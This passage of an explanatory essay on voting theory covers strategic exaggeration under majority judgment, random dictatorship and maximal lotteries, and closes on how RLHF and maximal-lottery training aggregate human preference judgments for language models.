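Maskin objects to all rules that use more than rankings, and names majority judgment as an example. If someone claims to prefer x to y, we can offer them the choice and see which they take. He knows of no similar experiment to verify how strongly they prefer x to y. Voters can therefore exaggerate under these rules, and they have a reason to do so even when there are only two candidates, a case in which voters who submit rankings have no reason to misreport.

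The running election supports his point. If only A and C are standing and the grades in the table are honest, A wins. But if the three voters who honestly grade C Good write Excellent instead, C, whom they prefer to A, wins. Under majority rule they would have had no reason to lie, and C would have won anyway by 5 to 4. If everyone in a two-candidate race gives one candidate the top grade and the other the bottom grade, majority judgment always elects the same candidate as majority rule.

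Laraki treats manipulation as the next question once voters share a language of grades, and using the median limits it. A voter who wants a candidate's final grade to be as close as possible to the one they think is right cannot gain by lying, for the same reason that lying doesn't help when voters choose a point on a line by taking the median of their proposals. But people electing a president usually care more about who wins than about whether the winner's grade is accurate. Balinski and Laraki accept that no rule is immune to lying by voters who care about the order of the candidates.

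Balinski and Laraki argue that majority judgment at least halves the opportunity to manipulate the result by exaggerating grades. In the example, the three voters can improve C's result by raising C's grade, but they cannot damage A's by lowering A's grade, because they already put A below the median. A rule that added up points would let them do both. Balinski and Laraki also calculated the effect of exaggeration in Orsay. If 38% of the Royal supporters who could have helped her against Bayrou by exaggerating had done so, he would have stayed ahead only narrowly, with 42.2% of voters grading him above Good, compared with 42.0% for her.

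They then drew 10,000 random samples from the Orsay ballots and tested several rules. In each sample, they took 30% of the voters who preferred the runner-up to the winner and had them raise the runner-up and lower the winner as far as was useful. The table gives the share of samples in which the original winner no longer won.

| Rule | Samples of 101 ballots | Samples of 201 ballots |
|---|---|---|
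| Sum of points | 87% | 92% |
| Borda count | 68% | 97% |
| Plurality | 64% | 88% |
| Approval of everyone graded Very Good or better | 40% | 25% |
| Majority votes on pairs | 17% | 82% |
| Majority judgment | 39% | 38% |

Balinski and Laraki conclude that majority judgment is more stable than the other methods. It clearly resists exaggeration better than adding up points, but pairwise voting did better in the smaller samples and approval voting in the larger ones. Exaggeration cannot make the runner-up beat the winner in a pairwise vote, so the figures for pairwise voting count cases in which exaggeration created a majority cycle.

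Maskin's objection therefore stands for two candidates. With more candidates, voters can also gain by lying about rankings, so the choice is between rules that differ in how much voters can manipulate them. The Orsay trial cannot show how much people would exaggerate when the result counts, because its result did not count and they had nothing to gain.

### Combining grades with rankings

Collecting both grades and rankings would let voters distinguish between two candidates they consider Good, but Kruger and Sanver (2021) found in *An Arrovian impossibility in combining ranking and evaluation* that Arrow's problem returns. Santos-García and Alcantud (2025), in *A characterization of pairwise dictatorial approbatory social welfare functions*, proved a related result for ballots that combine a ranking with a set of approved options. Unanimity and independence again lead to a dictator, in this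 case one for each pair of options.

Extra information does not remove the difficulty, as a simple case shows. Suppose a rule accepts any ranking together with any grades consistent with it, and consider only the profiles in which every voter grades every candidate Good. The grades then don't distinguish the candidates, but voters can still have any rankings. If the rule meets Arrow's other conditions on these profiles, his theorem implies that one voter is a dictator on them.

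Majority judgment escapes Arrow's theorem because its ballots don't collect rankings. If everyone slightly prefers x to y but grades both Good, the two candidates tie, and the result overrules no recorded preference. Balinski and Laraki would say that little is lost, since many voters don't have a full ranking in mind. A third of the Orsay voters gave their highest grade to more than one candidate. In another French trial, voters were asked to rank twelve candidates, and only 41% of the valid ballots ranked them all.

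Yet voters who give two candidates the same mark may still prefer one of them. In the 2002 approval trial, Balinski and Laraki tried to predict the runoff between Jacques Chirac and the far-right candidate Jean-Marie Le Pen by splitting the vote of anyone who had ticked both or neither. This gave Chirac 61%, but he won 89.3% in those precincts. Many people who had approved of neither man had a clear preference between them. Six grades hide fewer such preferences than two, as the accurate forecast of the 2007 runoff suggests. But each added grade makes it harder to be sure everyone uses the words the same way.

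## Maximal lotteries: settling cycles by chance

Another approach uses only voters' rankings, where majority judgment asks for more, and lets chance decide when the rankings don't settle the winner. Most voting rules already use chance to break ties. Brandt (2017) points out in *Rolling the Dice* that if two voters disagree about two options, no rule can name a winner without favouring one voter or one option, so officials draw lots. The rules below give chance a larger role. The votes determine each option's probability of winning, so the same ballots can elect A on one occasion and C on another.

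### Drawing one ballot from a hat

The simplest such rule is random dictatorship, which draws one ballot at random and elects the option it ranks first. Gibbard (1977) describes it in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*. In the running example, it elects A with probability 4/9, B with 3/9 and C with 2/9.

If society copies the entire drawn ballot, the rule achieves much of what Arrow wanted. The social ranking is always complete and transitive, and it respects every unanimous preference. The probability that society ranks x above y is the share of voters who do, so it depends only on opinions about x and y. All voters have the same chance of being drawn. Nobody can gain by lying, because a ballot matters only if it is drawn, and in that case the voter does best by having voted honestly. Gibbard proved that with three or more options, every strategy-proof rule that never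 elects an option everyone ranks below another amounts to drawing a ballot at random, though some ballots may be more likely to be drawn than others.

He still thought such rules "grossly defective" for community decisions. Once officials draw a ballot, that voter's choice decides the outcome and the other votes have no effect. If 99 of 100 voters want peace and one wants war, there is a 1% chance of war. The rule also misses compromises. Suppose one voter ranks x, z, y, another ranks y, z, x, and both like z almost as much as their favourite. Both would rather have z for certain than toss a coin between x and y, but the rule can only pick x or y. These faults matter less when the stakes are small, and Brandt notes that people use random dictatorship to assign objects fairly.

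### A game played with majority margins

Maximal lotteries, which Kreweras proposed in 1965 and Peter Fishburn studied in detail in 1984, use chance more sparingly. They can be explained with a game in which two players each secretly name an option. The player whose option most voters prefer wins points equal to the margin, and the other player loses the same number. These are the first player's points in the running election.

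| First player names | Second names A | Second names B | Second names C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 3 | −1 |
| B | −3 | 0 | 5 |
| C | 1 | −5 | 0 |

A player who always names the same option will lose to an opponent who expects it, so the player does better by choosing at random with suitable probabilities. A maximal lottery is a set of probabilities whose average score is not negative, whatever the opponent does. John von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that one exists. According to Brandt, there is only one if the number of voters is odd and nobody's ranking has ties.

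Let a, b and c be the probabilities of A, B and C. The average score must be at least zero against each option:

- against A, c − 3b ≥ 0;
- against B, 3a − 5c ≥ 0;
- against C, 5b − a ≥ 0.

The first two conditions give c ≥ 3b and a ≥ 5c/3, so a ≥ 5b. The third gives a ≤ 5b. Therefore a = 5b and c = 3b, and since the probabilities add up to 1, A has probability 5/9, B has 1/9 and C has 3/9.

We can check this by comparing the lottery with each option. Against A, it gains 3/9 × 1 when it produces C and loses 1/9 × 3 when it produces B. Against B, it gains 5/9 × 3 and loses 3/9 × 5. Against C, it gains 1/9 × 5 and loses 5/9 × 1. The gain and loss cancel each time, so no option beats the lottery on average, and neither does any other lottery.

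In a cycle of three options, a maximal lottery gives each option a probability proportional to the margin between the other two. B beats C by 7 to 2 but has a smaller chance of being chosen, because C beats A only narrowly. Split Cycle uses the same margins to elect A outright.

If one option beats every other, the maximal lottery always picks it. In the earlier story about drinks, it always picks beer, while random dictatorship picks coffee four times in nine. The maximal lottery thus protects majorities better than random dictatorship does, but at the expense of minorities.

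In *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015), Brandl, Brandt and Seedig proved that maximal lotteries are the only rule that meets two further conditions. First, if two separate electorates produce the same lottery, they must also produce it when they vote together. Second, if the list gains variants of an option that every voter ranks next to it, the other options' chances must stay the same, and the variants must split the original's chance in the same proportions as if they were the only options. The Borda count fails the second condition, as the nomination of similar candidates showed. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (2026) proves the theorem in a different formal setting and also shows that no rule without chance can meet both conditions, even if the second requires only that the other options' chances stay the same.

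Under maximal lotteries, unlike random dictatorship, voters can sometimes gain by misreporting their rankings. Suppose four voters rank A, B, C, four rank B, C, A, and one ranks C, A, B. The margins are 1 for A over B, 7 for B over C and 1 for C over A, so A wins with probability 7/9 and B and C with probability 1/9 each. If one of the voters who rank B, C, A submits C, B, A instead, B's margin over C falls to 5. This lowers the probability of A, the voter's last choice, to 5/7 and raises the probabilities of B and C to 1/7 each.

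### Arrow's conditions for lotteries

In his 1951 book, Arrow mentioned that allowing probabilities among the options might resolve his paradox. Brandl and Brandt (2017), in *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences*, worked out when it does. Their rules combine individuals' preferences between lotteries into a social preference between lotteries.

Their Pareto condition requires that if everyone likes lottery p at least as much as q, society does too, and that society strictly prefers p if anyone does. Their version of IIA requires society's preferences between lotteries over some set of options to depend only on individuals' preferences between those lotteries. The rule must also treat all voters alike. For both society and individuals, preferences between lotteries must not reverse after tiny changes in the probabilities, must be preserved by mixing (if p and q are both better than r,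 so is a coin toss between p and q), and must satisfy a technical symmetry condition, but they need not be transitive.

Brandl and Brandt proved that, under these assumptions and if voters may rank four or more options in any order, a rule can meet the conditions only if every voter prefers whichever of two lotteries is more likely to produce the better option. With five or more options, exactly one rule then meets the conditions. It adds up the voters' pairwise preferences, and the lotteries it ranks highest are the maximal lotteries.

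This does escape Arrow's theorem, but the assumption about voters is strong. Suppose someone values A at £101, B at £100 and C at nothing. Under the assumption, they must prefer a lottery with a 51% chance of A and a 49% chance of C to getting B for certain, because the lottery is more likely to beat B than to lose to it. If voters instead maximise expected utility, the impossibility returns unless each voter sorts the options into two classes, good and bad. Brandl and Brandt cite experiments in which people did compare lotteries by which was more likely to do better. This helps to defend the assumption as a description of how people choose, but it doesn't show that a society should ignore how bad C is.

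Even one person's preferences can form a cycle under this assumption. For example, a voter might rank a first, then b, c and d, and compare three lotteries. The first gives c for certain, the second gives a with probability 2/5 and otherwise d, and the third gives b with probability 3/5 and otherwise d. The first beats the second with probability 3/5. The second beats the third with probability 10/25 and loses to it with probability 9/25. The third beats the first with probability 3/5.

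The result also protects less against spoilers than its use of IIA suggests. In the running example, C wins for certain if only A and C stand. When B enters, C's chance falls to 3/9 and A's rises from zero to 5/9. This is consistent with Brandl and Brandt's condition because only the best choice from the list has changed, and society still prefers C to A by one vote.

### Combining judgments to train language models

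Developers of language models face a version of Arrow's problem when they train a model on people's judgments of which of two responses is better. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reward model learns to give each response a score that predicts these judgments, and the language model learns to produce responses with high scores. Since each response gets one number, the method turns conflicting opinions into a transitive ranking. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that with unlimited comparisons and a free choice of scores, this ranking is the same as the Borda count's. Adding near-copies of a response can therefore change the ranking, and near-copies are common because a model can phrase one answer in many ways. Reward models that compute scores from a limited set of features can even rank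 response x below response y when everybody prefers x.

Some writers draw a conclusion like Riker's. Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, infers from Arrow's theorem that no unique voting rule can align a model democratically. He also cites Sen's theorem that no rule can always respect unanimous preferences and also let even two people each decide a private matter of their own. He concludes that one model cannot suit everyone, and recommends that developers disclose their voting rules and build models for particular groups. *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* (2026) takes Arrow's theorem to show that no logically coherent definition of society's best interest is fair, consistent and non-dictatorial.

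Like Riker's argument, this one goes further than the theorem. Disclosure is a good idea either way, because different rules can produce different models from the same judgments.

Other researchers have asked which conditions to keep. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) treats Arrow's theorem as a design specification. In *Differential Voting*, An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026) devised training objectives that match different voting rules, so that developers can choose between them openly. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) measures how far a reward model's scores must depart from what its features allow if they are to respect unanimous and majority preferences.

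In *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) propose training the model towards a maximal lottery. They show that an existing family of methods, Nash learning from human feedback, already approximates one. In the version they tested, the model plays the margin game against itself. It produces several answers to a question, and each answer earns a reward equal to the average share of people who prefer it to the others.

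They trained copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, to name a favourite colour, using 2,048 comparisons by invented voters.

| Voters' rankings | RLHF | Maximal-lottery training |
|---|---|---|
| Two red, green, blue; three blue, red, green | Red almost always | Blue almost always |
| The same voters without green | Blue almost always | Blue almost always |
| Three voters in a symmetrical cycle | One colour always (green) | Each colour about a third of the time |

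In the first case, red wins the Borda count by 7 points to blue's 6, although three of the five voters rank blue first. The experiments confirm the theory's predictions about training, but only for three one-word answers. Maura-Rivero and colleagues also conclude from the first two rows that their method satisfies IIA. But a majority of voters rank blue first in both, so the test leaves out cycles, where adding an option can change the result, as adding B does in the running election.

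Halpern and colleagues also report that, under a standard model of how people make comparisons, maximal lotteries have the best possible guarantee against a large loss of total utility among rules that see only anonymous comparisons. In the worst case, the ratio of the best achievable utility to what maximal lotteries achieve is at most about half the Borda count's. Near-copies of an option can still change the lottery, although exact duplicates do no harm.

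Large minorities may also get nothing. If 51% of people prefer one answer to all others, the model always gives that answer. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) notes that a maximal lottery guarantees only a one-half chance of beating a rival, and that drawing several answers from it and letting the user choose does not fix this. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) instead proposes alignment in proportion to the population, which is closer to drawing a ballot from a hat.

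### Accountability, weak options and regret

A lottery makes it harder to hold anyone responsible, because recounting the ballots cannot show that the draw was honest. One remedy is to publish the probabilities and then hold the draw in public. *Mechanisms that play a game, not toss a coin* (2023) suggests another for random dictatorship. Each voter submits a whole number with their ballot, and the remainder when the sum is divided by the number of voters determines whose ballot counts. The nine voters could use the same method for their maximal lottery by assigning five of the nine possible remainders to A, one to B and three to C. If even one voter picks a number at random and keeps it secret, nobody else can steer the result.

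This does not help an official who has to give reasons for the decision, since C being drawn at random is not a reason to prefer it. But a maximal lottery needs a draw only when no option beats all the others, which was rare in Myers's larger polls.

The draw can also produce a weak option. C has a one-in-three chance, even though seven of the nine voters prefer B to C. C is included because every lottery without it loses to some option. Choosing A for certain loses to C, and any lottery that instead gives B a chance loses to A. An option that loses to every other never has any chance. But if just one of the voters who rank B, C, A moved A above C, A would beat both rivals and C's chance would drop to zero.

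The objection that a majority will regret the result of the draw is harder to answer. Before the draw, no majority can point to an option that does better on average, but afterwards some majority always prefers another option to the winner. Defenders can reply that this is true of any winner in a cycle. But the majorities differ in size, so the lottery overrules an average of 5.8 voters, while electing A outright overrules only five. In return, the lottery keeps A's supporters from winning every time opinion divides the same way.

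This kind of regret disappears if people can divide the outcome instead of drawing lots. Brandl and Brandt imagine 100 delegates whose majorities form a cycle among three of four proposed budgets. The maximal lottery gives these three proposals weights of 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3. Averaging the proposals with these weights produces a single budget, with 25% for education, 26.7% for transport, 30% for health and 18.3% for the military. This works only if the delegates judge a mixture of budgets as they would a lottery between them, which rules out diminishing returns from spending more on one department.
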